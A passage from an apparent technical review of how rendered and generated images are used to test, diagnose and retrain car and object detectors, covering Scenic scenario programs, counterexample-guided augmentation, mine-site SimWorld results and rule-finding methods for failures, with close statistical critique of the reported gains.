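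With standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference between two eight-run averages is √((s₁² + s₂²)/8). For precision on overlapping cars, this is √((6.1² + 3.2²)/8) = 2.4 points. With so few runs, the 95% margin is about 2.2 times the standard error, so the gain is 6.1 ± 5.4 points. The gain is probably real, but it could be anywhere from under 1 point to more than 11. The measured gain in recall is well within its margin, so recall may not have improved at all.

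The clearest result is the rise in AP, which is twice its margin. AP gives little weight to false boxes with lower confidence than the correct ones, so the improvement does not come only from the network dropping a few doubtful boxes. If the ± is actually a standard error, the margins would be wider and none of these gains would exceed them.

The claim of "no loss" on the Matrix images also needs a margin of error. The figures are consistent with no change, but also with a loss of about 3 points of precision or 2 points of recall.

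The way the researchers picked a network to report also affected the result. In a draft dated September 2018, Fremont and colleagues reported that precision rose from 62.6% to 78.8% on overlapping cars and from 66.2% to 72.2% on the Matrix images. They saved 50 versions of each network and took the highest precision and the highest recall, even if these came from different versions. They averaged over eight runs for the mixed training set but apparently not for the original one. In the later experiment, they saved ten versions, took both measures from the same version, and averaged over eight runs for both training sets. The gain in precision on overlapping cars shrank from 16 points to 6, and the gain on the Matrix images disappeared.

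### Better at overlap, or used to the program?

The 200 test images of overlapping cars came from the same program as the 250 added training images. Every image in both sets shows exactly two cars, with the same few car models and the same range of distances between them. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on these shared features rather than on overlap. A useful control would replace 250 Matrix images with scenes of two cars placed freely. If precision on overlapping cars rose just as much, the overlap in the training images would explain little of the gain.

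The labels could also have an effect. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues found the game's own boxes too loose and tightened them. They used a graphics card buffer to identify the pixels that belong to vehicles, then used each pixel's depth to separate a near car from one behind it. Their boxes therefore enclose only the visible part of a car. If the boxes of Fremont and colleagues also include the hidden part, the network would partly be learning a different labelling rule from the 250 new images.

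A second experiment by Fremont and colleagues rules out much of this. They rendered 1,000 images from a general two-car program and 1,000 from the overlap program, so both groups had the same car models, the same number of cars and presumably the same labelling rule. They trained SqueezeDet on 1,000-image mixtures of the two groups and tested it on 400 new images from each program. The figures are again averages over eight runs.

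| Share of overlap images in training | Recall, overlap | Precision, overlap | Recall, two-car | Precision, two-car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.1 ± 1.4 | 94.6 ± 1.1 | 95.7 ± 0.5 | 96.5 ± 1.0 |
| 10% | 86.9 ± 1.7 | 93.9 ± 2.5 | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 95.3 ± 2.1 |
| 20% | 89.7 ± 1.4 | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 96.0 ± 0.6 | 96.5 ± 0.7 |
| 30% | 90.1 ± 1.8 | 96.0 ± 1.6 | 96.5 ± 0.6 | 96.5 ± 0.9 |

The detector's problem here was missing cars, and its recall on overlapping cars rose by 8 points, with a margin of less than 2. Most of the gain came from the first 20%, and going from 20% to 30% made no measurable difference. Performance on ordinary two-car scenes did not get worse. This is stronger evidence than the Matrix experiment provided that training on a hard case helps with that case.

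These results don't show whether the network handles overlap better in images from other sources. The Matrix test images offer a weak check, since they come from another source and many probably contain overlapping cars. The network's scores on them did not change, so there is no sign that the benefit carried over, although a small benefit could fall within the margin of error. Scoring only the overlapping cars in those images would be a better test, and using photographs of half-hidden cars would be better still.

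### Training on the network's own errors

Fremont and colleagues picked overlapping cars because they seemed an obvious hard case. Fremont concedes that a developer could easily write programs that miss an important failure. An alternative is to choose training images based on the network's errors, as Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues did in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018). They define a counterexample as an image on which the detector's precision or recall falls below 75%.

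Their image generator is much simpler than a video game. It pastes pictures of cars onto pictures of roads, with 36 cars and 35 backgrounds to choose from. Fourteen numbers describe each image: the background, the choice and positions of one to three cars, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. For each background, a person marks where cars may stand and how large they should look at the near and far ends of the road. The procedure then runs as a loop:

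1. Draw values for the 14 numbers and compose the image, with its labels.
2. Run the detector on it.
3. If the image is a counterexample, keep it and record its settings. Otherwise discard it.
4. After collecting enough counterexamples, add them to the training set and retrain.

SqueezeDet, trained on 1,500 random images from this generator, reached 98% precision and recall on 750 others. Dreossi and colleagues then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four sampling methods, adding half of each set to the training set and keeping the other half for testing. For comparison, they also retrained the network with standard augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing training images. The table gives the results, averaged over five experiments, on a mixed test set with equal numbers of counterexamples from all four methods.

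| Training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,500 images | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| With standard augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| With counterexamples from uniform random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| With counterexamples at least a set distance apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| With counterexamples from a Halton sequence | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| With counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling | 78.4% | 78.7% |

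A Halton sequence spreads its points more evenly than random draws do, and Dreossi and colleagues credit its good result to the greater variety of images. It took 92 seconds to find each counterexample, compared with 30 for uniform sampling. Cross-entropy sampling adjusts its distribution as it runs, which makes it good at finding similar errors. Its counterexamples raised precision about as much as those from the other methods but barely improved recall.

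The first row overstates the gains. Every test image is in the set because the original network failed on it, and some of those failures were narrow enough that a second network, trained on the same data from a different random start, might have avoided them. Almost any retrained network would therefore beat the original on these images. The comparison with standard augmentation is fairer because neither network was used to select the test images. In that comparison, uniformly sampled counterexamples have an advantage of about 7 points in both precision and recall. As in the overlap experiment, the training and test images come from the same generator.

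These failures are also rare. Uniform sampling found 103 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, so fixing every such failure would barely change the average score on random images. To find more, Dreossi and colleagues looked for patterns in the recorded settings. The most common cars in the errors were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat. The most common backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre, all rich in detail. Sampling around such patterns produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts. Adding 250 images found this way gave a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 88.1% on the mixed test set, about the same as adding 750 from uniform sampling.

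Repeating the loop improved the network, but new searches still found images it handled poorly. The first retraining raised precision on held-out counterexamples from the first round from 70% to 82%, but a new search found images on which precision was only 59%. After the second retraining, another search found images with a precision of 53%. The third retraining raised precision on those images to 88%, while precision on the first batch fell from 86% to 84%. Meanwhile, precision on the original random test set rose from 98.5% to 99.7%, so retraining did not make the network worse on ordinary images.

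The first three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat this increase in search time as an informal measure of confidence in the network. This is reasonable for images that the generator can produce, but the measure does not cover car models or weather that the generator lacks. The testing toolkit described in *VERIFAI* (2019) includes the same loop, with a choice of sampling methods and a table of recorded errors.

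### Results on real photographs

None of the retraining experiments so far tested on real road photographs. Dreossi and colleagues avoided real images so that all their data would come from one source, and left them to future work. Evidence on real images comes from studies that trained on rendered images more broadly, without focusing on a particular hard case.

Johnson-Roberson and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 10,000, 50,000 or 200,000 rendered Matrix images and tested it on 7,481 photographs from the KITTI benchmark, with the strict overlap threshold of 70%. They compared it with the same network trained on 2,975 photographs from Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. The networks trained on 50,000 and 200,000 rendered images clearly beat the one trained on photographs in all three of KITTI's difficulty classes, including the two that contain partly hidden and barely visible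 cars.

The rendered sets that gave better results than Cityscapes were 17 and 67 times its size, and Johnson-Roberson and colleagues conclude that a rendered image appears to be less useful for training than a real one because light, colour and texture vary less in the game. Using more images made up for this. Results improved a lot from 10,000 to 50,000 images and less from 50,000 to 200,000. Longer training on the 50,000 images made the results worse, so the last improvement came from the additional images. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to Cityscapes. Its labels are outlines, and the researchers fitted boxes to a coarse version of them, which could lower a network's score under a strict threshold.

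More recently, *SimWorld* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) used rendered images to supplement photographs instead of replacing them. The study dealt with self-driving trucks in open-pit mines, for which few labelled photographs exist. The researchers had a digital copy of a mine and a set of images rendered from it, called PMScenes. They also trained an image generator, based on the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, on photographs and their labels from AutoMine, a collection from real mines. Given the labels of a simulated scene, the generator produces a picture with the same layout that looks more like a photograph. The contents of the scene still come from the simulator, so the labels remain usable.

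Li and colleagues trained five detectors in five ways and compared their performance on AutoMine photographs. The figures are AP at an overlap threshold of 50%, averaged over the object classes. (The published table seems to have its two headings swapped, since it lists lower values for this threshold than for the average that includes stricter ones.)

| Detector | AutoMine only | KITTI photographs first | Rendered images first | Generated images first | Rendered and real mixed |
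|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 70.2 | 68.0 | 71.0 | 72.3 | 70.6 |
| SSD | 79.7 | 82.5 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| YOLOv5 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| DETR | 72.3 | 79.3 | 80.1 | 81.9 | 79.5 |
| DiffusionDet | 82.4 | 82.7 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 83.5 |

In the three columns marked "first", each detector trained on the named images and then on AutoMine. Starting with rendered images improved all five detectors by between 1 and 11 points over AutoMine alone. It also gave better results than starting with KITTI's real street photographs in every case. Rendered images of a mine apparently prepare a detector for a real mine better than real photographs of city streets do, so the content of training images can matter more than whether they are real.

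The order of training also mattered. For four of the five detectors, training on rendered images first and then on real ones worked better than mixing the two from the start, probably because a detector that finishes on photographs can unlearn the artificial look of the rendered images. Li and colleagues also tested five networks that assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. For these, mixing beat training on rendered images first by 8 to 12 points, so there is no general rule for how to combine the two sources.

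Generated images gave the best result for every detector, but the advantage over plain rendered images was only 0.4 to 1.9 points. Li and colleagues report one figure per combination, without repeated runs, and AP in the SqueezeDet experiments varied by 1 or 2 points from run to run, so a single difference of this size means little. The agreement across all five comparisons is better evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, generated images would win all five only about once in 32 tries. For the networks that classify pixels, the advantage was 12 to 14 points, which is far too large to attribute to chance in training.

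Some of that advantage may come from the real photographs used to train the generator. Both those and the test photographs came from AutoMine, so the generated images could reproduce colours and textures of the mines in the test. A developer with no photographs of the target site could not expect the same benefit. The scores are also averages over all test photographs, so they don't show whether the simulated fog, blizzards and dust storms in PMScenes made the detectors any better in real bad weather.

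## From one misread image to a class of failures

Fremont and colleagues had to guess in advance that overlapping cars would be hard for the detector, and Dreossi and colleagues collected hundreds of errors before looking for patterns. A developer often has just one error and wants to know what caused it. In another experiment with SqueezeDet, Fremont and colleagues started from a single misread image. They varied its scene in nine ways to find the features responsible, then retrained the network on new scenes with some of those features.

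### The misread scene

The image shows one car from behind, at a slight angle. The network trained on 4,000 general scenes drew three boxes, so recall was 100% and precision 33.3%. The researchers copied the scene's values into a program with nothing random in it, which reproduces the scene exactly (the numbers here are rounded):

```
param time = 12 * 60
param weather = 'EXTRASUNNY'
ego = Car at (-628.8, -540.6), facing -359.2 deg
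Car at (-625.4, -530.8), facing 8.3 deg,
    with model CarModel.models['DOMINATOR'],
    with color CarColor.withBytes([187, 162, 157])
```

According to the coordinates, the car is 9.8 metres ahead of the camera car and 3.5 metres to the right. The two cars' headings differ by only 7.5 degrees, but the line of sight to the car points 19.6 degrees to the right, so the car's heading is about 27 degrees from the line of sight. In Scenic, this angle is called the apparent heading. At 0 degrees, the camera sees only the back of a car, and more of the side comes into view as the angle grows.

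### Nine variations

When a scene is written as a program, a tester can vary some values and keep the rest fixed. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) takes the same approach with generated images, changing one attribute at a time.

Fremont and colleagues wrote their nine programs in three rounds and rendered 150 images from each.

| Round | What varies | Precision | Recall |
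|---|---|---|---|
| – | nothing (the original image) | 33.3% | 100% |
| 1 | car model and colour | 80.3% | 100% |
| 1 | background | 50.5% | 99.3% |
| 1 | small changes of position and heading | 62.8% | 100% |
| 2 | position, but the car stays close | 53.1% | 99.3% |
| 2 | position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% | 98.6% |
| 2 | position and angle | 67.5% | 100% |
| 2 | background, model and colour | 61.3% | 100% |
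| 3 | position, but close and at the same apparent angle | 52.4% | 100% |
| 3 | model, with the car close | 58.6% | 100% |

The program varies the background by moving both cars together to random places on the map, so the car keeps its position relative to the camera. The `mutate` statement makes the small changes.

Recall barely changes, since 99.3% means one missed car in 150 images. Nearly all the errors are extra boxes. With one car per image, 50% precision corresponds to one extra box in every image, and 80% to one extra box in two out of every five images.

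After the first round, Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model and colour mattered most, its local position and orientation less, and the background least. They used the later rounds to work out which aspects of the position mattered, and settled on three contributing features: the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the angle of view.

### A failing image is a poor baseline

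Every program scored at least 17 points above the original image. This is weak evidence about causes, because the researchers had picked that image for its errors. Suppose a detector draws extra boxes in 10% of images because of accidental pixel patterns unrelated to any nameable feature. If a tester takes one of these images and changes the car's colour, the detector gets 90% of the new images right. Changing the car model, its position or the background gives the same result, so each feature looks like the cause even though none of them is.

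The program with small changes gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Its scenes stay close to the original, yet precision rises by 29 points. However, the changes are not tiny, because `mutate` shifts both cars by about a metre along each axis, which at this distance typically changes the apparent heading by about 9 degrees. It also alters the cars' colours, according to the source code of Scenic's library for the game. A better baseline would move the car by a few centimetres and keep its colour the same.

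Comparing the variants with each other largely avoids the problem, since all of them produce new images. Fremont and colleagues relied on four such comparisons after the first round:

| Feature | Precision with the feature held fixed | Precision with it varied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and colour (random backgrounds) | 50.5% | 61.3% | 10.8 |
| View angle (any position) | 58.9% | 67.5% | 8.6 |
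| Closeness (same view angle) | 52.4% | 58.9% | 6.5 |
| Model (close cars only) | 53.1% | 58.6% | 5.5 |

If the detector drew one to three boxes in every image, one of them correct, then each image's precision is 100%, 50% or 33%, and the 95% margin on a gap is at most about 7 points. Without that assumption, the margin could be as large as about 11 points. The gaps for view angle and for model and colour together are therefore probably real. But nine programs make 36 pairs, so one or two gaps would exceed a 95% margin by chance even if no feature mattered.

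The last two rows are more of a problem. Fremont and colleagues take the 6.5-point gap to confirm that closeness matters, and the 5.5-point gap to suggest that the model has little effect among close cars. But the two gaps are nearly equal and both are within the margin, so they can't support opposite conclusions.

Other results give better evidence that closeness hurts detection. Precision was 53.1% when the car stayed close and 67.5% when its position and angle were free. For close cars, fixing the view angle barely changed precision (52.4% against 53.1%). If the program for close cars left the angle free, as its description suggests, then angle has little effect once the car is near the camera.

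### Features that matter in combination

The background seemed least important because varying it alone raised precision the least. Arranging four of the results by what varies gives a different picture:

| | Original place | Random places |
|---|---|---|
| Original car | 33.3% (one image) | 50.5% |
| Random model and colour | 80.3% | 61.3% |

With random cars, moving from the original place to random places lowers precision by 19 points, well beyond even the wider margin. So the background matters, and the original place is easier than average for most cars. Changing the car adds 47 points in that place but only 11 elsewhere. The original error may have come from the combination of this car and this place, although the top left figure is from a single image that the researchers picked because the detector failed on it. Fremont and colleagues do not discuss this comparison.

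Testing one feature at a time can miss such effects. Suppose a detector fails whenever a car is close or pale. Starting from a close, pale car, a tester changes only the distance, and the detector still fails because the car is pale. If the tester changes only the colour, the detector still fails because the car is close. Neither feature seems to matter, although together they explain every failure. If the detector instead fails only when a car is both close and pale, a tester who starts from a distant, dark car and changes only the distance or only the colour never sees a failure.

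*From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which tests pedestrian detection by varying selected conditions and holding the others constant, may include a real case of this kind. The system failed on an adult at short distance, which suggested an interaction with background clutter. The researchers then looked more closely at how well pedestrians stand out from their surroundings.

None of the nine programs varied colour without also varying the model or the car's position, so the effect of colour alone is unknown. According to the published descriptions, none varied the time or weather either, so the error may depend on strong midday sun, for example through reflections or shadows.

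The thorough solution is to test every combination of settings. Five features with two settings each require 2⁵ = 32 programs, or 4,800 images at 150 per program, compared with six programs for the original scene and five single changes. Fremont and colleagues needed at most several seconds to sample and render an image, so the whole set would take some hours. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) analyses planned sets of images with analysis of variance (ANOVA), a statistical method that divides the variation in a score among the factors behind it. With enough combinations, ANOVA can also estimate how much two factors matter jointly. In one of the paper's experiments, background complexity was the main feature that the model wrongly relied on.

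Another option is to collect many failures and count which combinations of scene features recur. Dreossi and colleagues did this with 500 counterexamples, 13 of which showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. They conclude that the model does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. But that is only 2.6% of the counterexamples, and the count means little unless we know how often the same combination occurs in images that the detector handles correctly. Later work by Kim and colleagues automatically compares images that a detector handles correctly with those it gets wrong.

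### Retraining on close-up cars

To repair the network, Fremont and colleagues wrote a program for close cars in general. They let the model vary, partly because they judged it unimportant at short range and partly to keep the new images diverse. A second version adds a requirement on the view angle (the last line below):

```
wiggle = Range(-10 deg, 10 deg)
ego = Car with roadDeviation wiggle
c = Car offset by (Range(-5, 5), Range(7, 12)),
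    with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)
require abs((apparent heading of c) - 27 deg) <= 10 deg
```

The researchers replaced 400 of the 1,000 one-car images in the training set, or 10% of all 4,000 images, and retrained the network. For comparison, they also filled those 400 places with altered copies of the misread image. They randomly cropped each copy by 10 to 20% on every side, flipped it with a 50% probability and blurred it by a varying amount. They then tested all the networks on 400 general scenes with one to four cars.

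| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Altered copies of the misread image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Close cars | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Close cars gave the best precision, 4.5 points above the original network, with recall 1.1 points lower. One plausible reason is that the original training set contained fairly few close cars. The general programs place cars uniformly within 30 metres of the camera. In an open field, 16% of cars would be within 12 metres, since area grows with the square of distance. On a narrow road the share is higher, but still below 40%. The replacement raised the share to between half and two thirds of the one-car images.

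Fremont and colleagues attribute the weaker results to overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training images that do not carry over to new ones. This is plausible for the altered copies, because cropping, flipping and blurring leave the same car on the same road at noon, and these copies made up 40% of the one-car images. The replacement also removed 400 varied images, and that loss alone could have lowered precision. Training on only the remaining 3,600 images would separate the two explanations.

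The altered copies are also a weak baseline. Dreossi and colleagues raised precision by applying nearly the same operations to half of a varied training set, so the poor result here is probably due more to copying one image 400 times than to cropping and blurring in general.

Fremont and colleagues suggest that the network trained on the shallow-angle images overfit to their narrow range of angles. The angle requirement excludes oncoming cars and nearly all cars to the left of the camera, whereas the general close-up program includes both. To test this explanation, the researchers could have scored the network separately on close cars inside and outside the range. If it had overfit, it should score high inside the range and low outside it.

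It is also unclear how much of the difference between the networks is due to chance. Fremont and colleagues give one figure for each training set, with no spread and no mention of repeated runs. If precision varies between training runs with a standard deviation of s, the 95% margin on the difference between two runs is 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.8s. A gain of 4.5 points exceeds this margin only if s is below 1.6 points.

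The overlap experiments, which averaged eight runs each, give some idea of s. If their ± figures are standard deviations, s ranged from 2.3 to 6.1 points for networks trained mostly on Matrix images and from 0.5 to 2.5 points for those trained only on images from scenario programs. The second group is closer to the networks here, though its precision was around 95%, which leaves less room for variation. The gain from close cars may therefore be real, but one run per training set can't establish it. The 1.1-point gain from shallow-angle images and all the differences in recall are too small to interpret. The 8.7-point difference between close cars and altered copies is the best supported, since it exceeds the margin for any s below 3.1.

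Retraining may not have been necessary. Fremont notes that the main type of error was extra boxes with lower confidence than the correct ones, so a higher confidence threshold might have removed many of the extra boxes. Comparing the original network at several thresholds with the retrained one would show how much the new images help.

The published results also omit the retrained network's output on the misread image and on the nine sets of variants. The general test set shows whether the network improved overall, but not whether this fault is gone. Running the variants again would also help reveal any new faults from the retraining. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure*, a training penalty reduced one model's measured sensitivity to background complexity from 89.8 to 9.8, but its sensitivity to camera angle, which the penalty did not target, rose from 2.2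 to 134.5.

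## Rules that say when a detector fails

A tester who varies one scene by hand learns only about the features they thought to vary. Kim and colleagues leave that choice to an algorithm. They draw many scenes from a scenario program, record which ones the detector gets wrong, and search the scene features for a short rule that sets the failures apart. The method has five steps:

1. Draw scenes from the program and render them, keeping each scene's list of values.
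2. Run SqueezeDet on each image and mark the image correct if its F1 exceeds 0.8 and incorrect otherwise.
3. Attach the mark to the scene's values. This gives a table with one row per scene and columns for the hour, the weather, each car's model and colour, and so on.
4. Run a rule finder on the table.
5. Write the best rule back into the program, render new images and count the failures.

The rule finder uses only the columns of the table, not the pixels, so Kim and colleagues added some columns that the game does not supply, such as the distance from the camera to the car.

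### Decision trees and anchors

Kim and colleagues tried two methods for finding rules. The first, a decision tree, repeatedly splits the table in two. At each step, it tries every feature and cut-off and keeps the split that leaves the two parts least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of failures in a group. It is 0 if all scenes in the group have the same mark.

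In an invented example, 35 of 100 scenes are failures, so the impurity is 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.455. A split at 10 metres gives 30 close scenes with 24 failures and 70 distant ones with 11. The two parts have impurities of 0.32 and 0.265, with a weighted average of 0.281. If no other split gives a lower average, the tree starts with this one and then divides each part in the same way. Every path from the top of the finished tree to an end point is a rule, for example "closer than 10 metres and after 7:30".

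The second method starts from a single case. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced anchors to explain individual predictions. An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies and that almost determines the model's output. For example, the model might give the same output for 95% of random inputs that satisfy the rule. This percentage is the anchor's precision, and the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule is its coverage. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, the anchor is "no education beyond high school", because the model almost always predicts a low salary for people who fit that rule, whatever their other details.

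The algorithm builds an anchor one condition at a time. Suppose a model predicts failure for a scene with a white bus 7 metres away at 9:00. The model also predicts failure for 35% of random scenes, 70% of scenes with a car within 9 metres, 55% of scenes with a bus, and only 36% of scenes after 8:00. The algorithm picks the distance condition, then tries adding each of the others to it. If the model predicts failure for 96% of scenes with a bus within 9 metres, the algorithm stops there.

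Estimating each of these percentages requires many predictions, and rendering an image for each prediction would take too long. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict the mark from the scene features, and then looked for anchors of the forest. An anchor's precision therefore describes the forest, and checking whether SqueezeDet behaves the same way requires new images.

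Anchors can also overlap but predict opposite outcomes. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports such conflicts in all three of its datasets, which cover income, reoffending and loans. Kim and colleagues' best success and failure rules do not overlap, because in each scenario at least one condition in the success rule contradicts a condition in the failure rule.

### Using the network's activations

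Both rule finders treat SqueezeDet as a black box. In a variant, Kim and colleagues also looked at a layer inside it that keeps only the largest value from each small patch of the feature map. They recorded which of the layer's neurons were on or off for each image, then used a decision tree to find the on/off pattern that best matched the images SqueezeDet got right, and another for those it got wrong.

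They then split each mark in two, depending on whether the image fits the pattern, and the rule finders look for scene features that predict each of the four resulting marks. The idea is that images with the same pattern are more alike, so a rule for them should be easier to find.

This helped with rules for success. For instance, the precision of anchors for correct detection in the first scenario rose from 72.7% to 89.4%. But for failure rules, it lowered the failure rate in five of eight comparisons. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between the patterns and failure. The failure patterns had support of at most 28%, compared with 51 to 82% for the success patterns.

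### Four scenarios

Kim and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 10,000 images from the game, with one to four cars each. They then wrote four programs, all set between 6:00 and 18:00:

- In Scenario 1, a car stands across a striped traffic island at the entrance to an elevated road.
- In Scenario 2, one car partly hides another at a T-junction.
- In Scenario 3, three cars merge into the camera car's lane at a place where the sun rises straight ahead.
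- In Scenario 4, the nearest of four cars cuts into the lane while an oncoming car strays over the centre line.

For each scenario, the researchers rendered 950 images to learn rules from and another 950 to test those rules. Few test images matched the failure rules, so they also rendered 500 new images from each refined program. The table shows the rule with the highest failure rate in each scenario.

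| Scenario | Failure rule | Failures, original program | Failures, refined program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one particular car model, at most 8.84 m away, x coordinate at most −200.76 | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| 2 | first car less than 11.3 m away, after 7:30, any weather except "neutral" | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| 3 | "neutral" weather, before 8:00, first car's heading at most 218°, third car's red value at most 95 | 38.3% | 83.4% |
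| 4 | three cars of specified models, two of them in specified colour ranges | 10.4% | 57.3% |

With 500 images, the 95% margin on each refined rate is at most 4.4 points, so chance can't explain any of these increases. Kim and colleagues picked the best of four rules using the same 500 images, which inflates the figures slightly but can't account for gains of 17 to 53 points.

Anchors without activations gave the best rule in Scenarios 1, 3 and 4. In Scenario 2, the tree with activations did best, but two other methods were only about 3 points behind. In Scenario 4, the tree with activations reached only 9.9%, no better than the original program.

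The F1 rule is stricter for images with few cars, so a "failure" also means different things in different scenarios. In Scenario 1, a single extra box makes the image a failure. In Scenario 4, an image can count as correct even if the detector misses the car that cuts in. Kim and colleagues do not say how many failures were missed cars and how many were extra boxes, although the two have very different consequences on the road.

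### The car on the traffic island

The program for Scenario 1 fixes the camera at one spot on the map, at x = −209.09. It puts the other car at a random point on the visible kerb, in the right half of the view and 5 to 20 metres away, at any angle up to 90 degrees from the camera's heading. Refining the program takes three changes (slightly simplified here):

```
otherCar = Car at spot, facing badAngle relative to ego.heading,
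    with model CarModel.models['PRANGER']
require (distance to otherCar) <= 8.84
require otherCar.position.x < -200.76
```

`PRANGER` is the game's name for a park ranger's SUV. The last line requires this car to be less than 8.3 metres east of the camera. Given the distance limit, this line excludes only cars that are almost due east and more than 8.3 metres away, so it has very little effect. In short, the detector fails on 87.2% of images that show a ranger's SUV between 5 and 8.84 metres away.

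The best rule for success has a single condition, an x coordinate of at least −198.1. That boundary is 11 metres east of the camera, and Kim and colleagues note that at this location the condition amounts to a distance of more than about 11 metres. The detector was right on 89.4% of the test images that meet the condition, compared with 65.3% for the whole scenario.

Both rules and the 11.3-metre limit in Scenario 2 fit the earlier finding that close cars cause extra boxes. The rules don't show how much the car model matters, because Kim and colleagues give no failure rate for other models at the same distance. Three more sets of images would settle this: other cars close by, ranger's SUVs far away, and other cars far away.

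### Few failures fit the rules

A rule can have a high failure rate and still miss most failures. If the game's 14 listed models are equally likely, about 7.1% of the scenes in Scenario 1 contain a ranger's SUV. Even if all of these SUVs were close enough for the rule to apply, its 87.2% failure rate would give only 6.2 failures per 100 scenes. The detector fails on 34.7 per 100, so the rule covers at most 18% of them.

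The rules for Scenarios 3 and 4 are far narrower. In Scenario 3, the conditions on weather, hour and colour alone fit 1/14 × 2/12 × 96/256 of all scenes, or one in 224, if each value is equally likely. About 4 of the 950 scenes used for learning would meet them. The rule for Scenario 4 specifies three car models and three colour ranges, which together fit about one scene in 180,000. An anchor always fits the scene it starts from, so this one probably matched only that scene out of the 950.

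Surprisingly, such a rule raised the failure rate from 10.4% to 57.3% on new images. One or two of its conditions may account for most of the increase. If so, a shorter rule would cover many more failures at a similar failure rate. One such condition could be that the car that cuts in has to be a `PATRIOT`, a model missing from the list in the corresponding success rule.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the failure rules had very low recall on the test images, and zero in some cases. They also report that the best failure rules cover 69 to 96% of the original feature space, but this can't be a share of scenes, because the rules are too narrow. Rules based on neurons often have low recall too. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) tested rules that use a network's activations to infer what an image shows. Average precision was above 99%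 on both handwritten digits and tissue samples, but recall was only 60% on the digits and 46% on the tissue samples.

Retraining on scenes from one refined program may therefore fix only a small share of the detector's failures. It would make sense for a developer to collect several rules, add up the share of failures they cover, and accept a broader rule even if the detector fails less often on the scenes it describes.

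### Fixed cameras and stray pedestrians

Each program fixes the camera's position and heading, so all images from a scenario have much the same background. This made rules easier to find but ties them to the location. A rule that uses an x coordinate of −198.1 doesn't apply elsewhere on the map, and a heading of 218° indicates a car's angle to the camera only if the camera's heading stays the same. Distances and relative angles transfer better to other locations. Car names are also specific to the game, so a developer would have to translate `PRANGER` into properties such as height, shape or markings before looking for similar cars in photographs.

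All the distributions in the four programs are uniform, and the failure rates depend on this. Failures may cluster at one end of a rule's range, for example among cars at 5 to 6 metres. A program that drew distances in realistic proportions would then give a different failure rate for the same rule.

The detector also often mistook stray pedestrians for cars, and the table has no column for pedestrians, so no rule can account for them. If pedestrians caused errors in 15% of the images at random, even the best possible rule for predicting success would be right only 85% of the time. Kim and colleagues suspect this is why anchors did not beat decision trees in Scenario 2. They planned to switch to a simulator that gives full control over the scene, such as CARLA.

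### Prediction and cause

Pedestrians can also mislead a rule finder. If the game put more people on the street at certain hours, the hour would predict failure even if the light made no difference. The success rule in Scenario 1 has a similar but harmless flaw, since it includes the x coordinate as a stand-in for distance. The coordinate itself can't affect SqueezeDet, which has no access to the game's coordinates.

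The car model may also be a proxy for some other feature that causes the failures. The ranger's SUV is large and has roof lights and markings, any of which could confuse the detector. The game also includes the `GRANGER`, the civilian SUV that the ranger's SUV is based on. A tester could render the 500 scenes from the refined program again with the `GRANGER`. If the failure rate stayed near 87%, the lights and markings would probably not be the cause.

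Conditions from a decision tree need similar care. In Scenario 2, the rules for success and failure both require a time after 7:30 and any weather except "neutral", because the two end points share the splits above them in the tree. The rules differ only in the distance they require and in the car model, which only the success rule specifies.

A tester who can't render a scene again can instead compare similar examples that already exist. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, studied a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, using 24,424 pedestrians rendered in the simulator CARLA. The network performed better on some of CARLA's pedestrian models than on others. To find out why, they paired each pedestrian of one model with the most similar pedestrian of another, based on distance, visibility, size and position in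 the image. They dropped pairs that were not similar enough and compared the network's performance within the remaining pairs.

Suppose the network scores 10 points lower on pedestrian model A than on model B, but only 2 points lower within matched pairs. Most of the gap then comes from something other than the model itself, such as model A being farther away on average. The researchers found that the pedestrian model itself caused the weak performance in only some cases. Matching can account only for recorded features, so it would not have caught the stray pedestrians in Grand Theft Auto V.

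Choosing the successes carefully can also filter out accidental features. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) studied networks that process images of people's faces in a car. They point out that a set of failing images might happen to show only people with blue eyes, although eye colour has no effect. They therefore used a score-guided search to generate, for each failing image, a very similar one that the network handles correctly. If both groups contain blue eyes, eye colour doesn't distinguish failures from successes, so the rules should leave it out. The researchers tested 26 sets of rules on 500 new images each, and in 25 cases the network did significantly worse than on random images.

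### Describing failures on photographs

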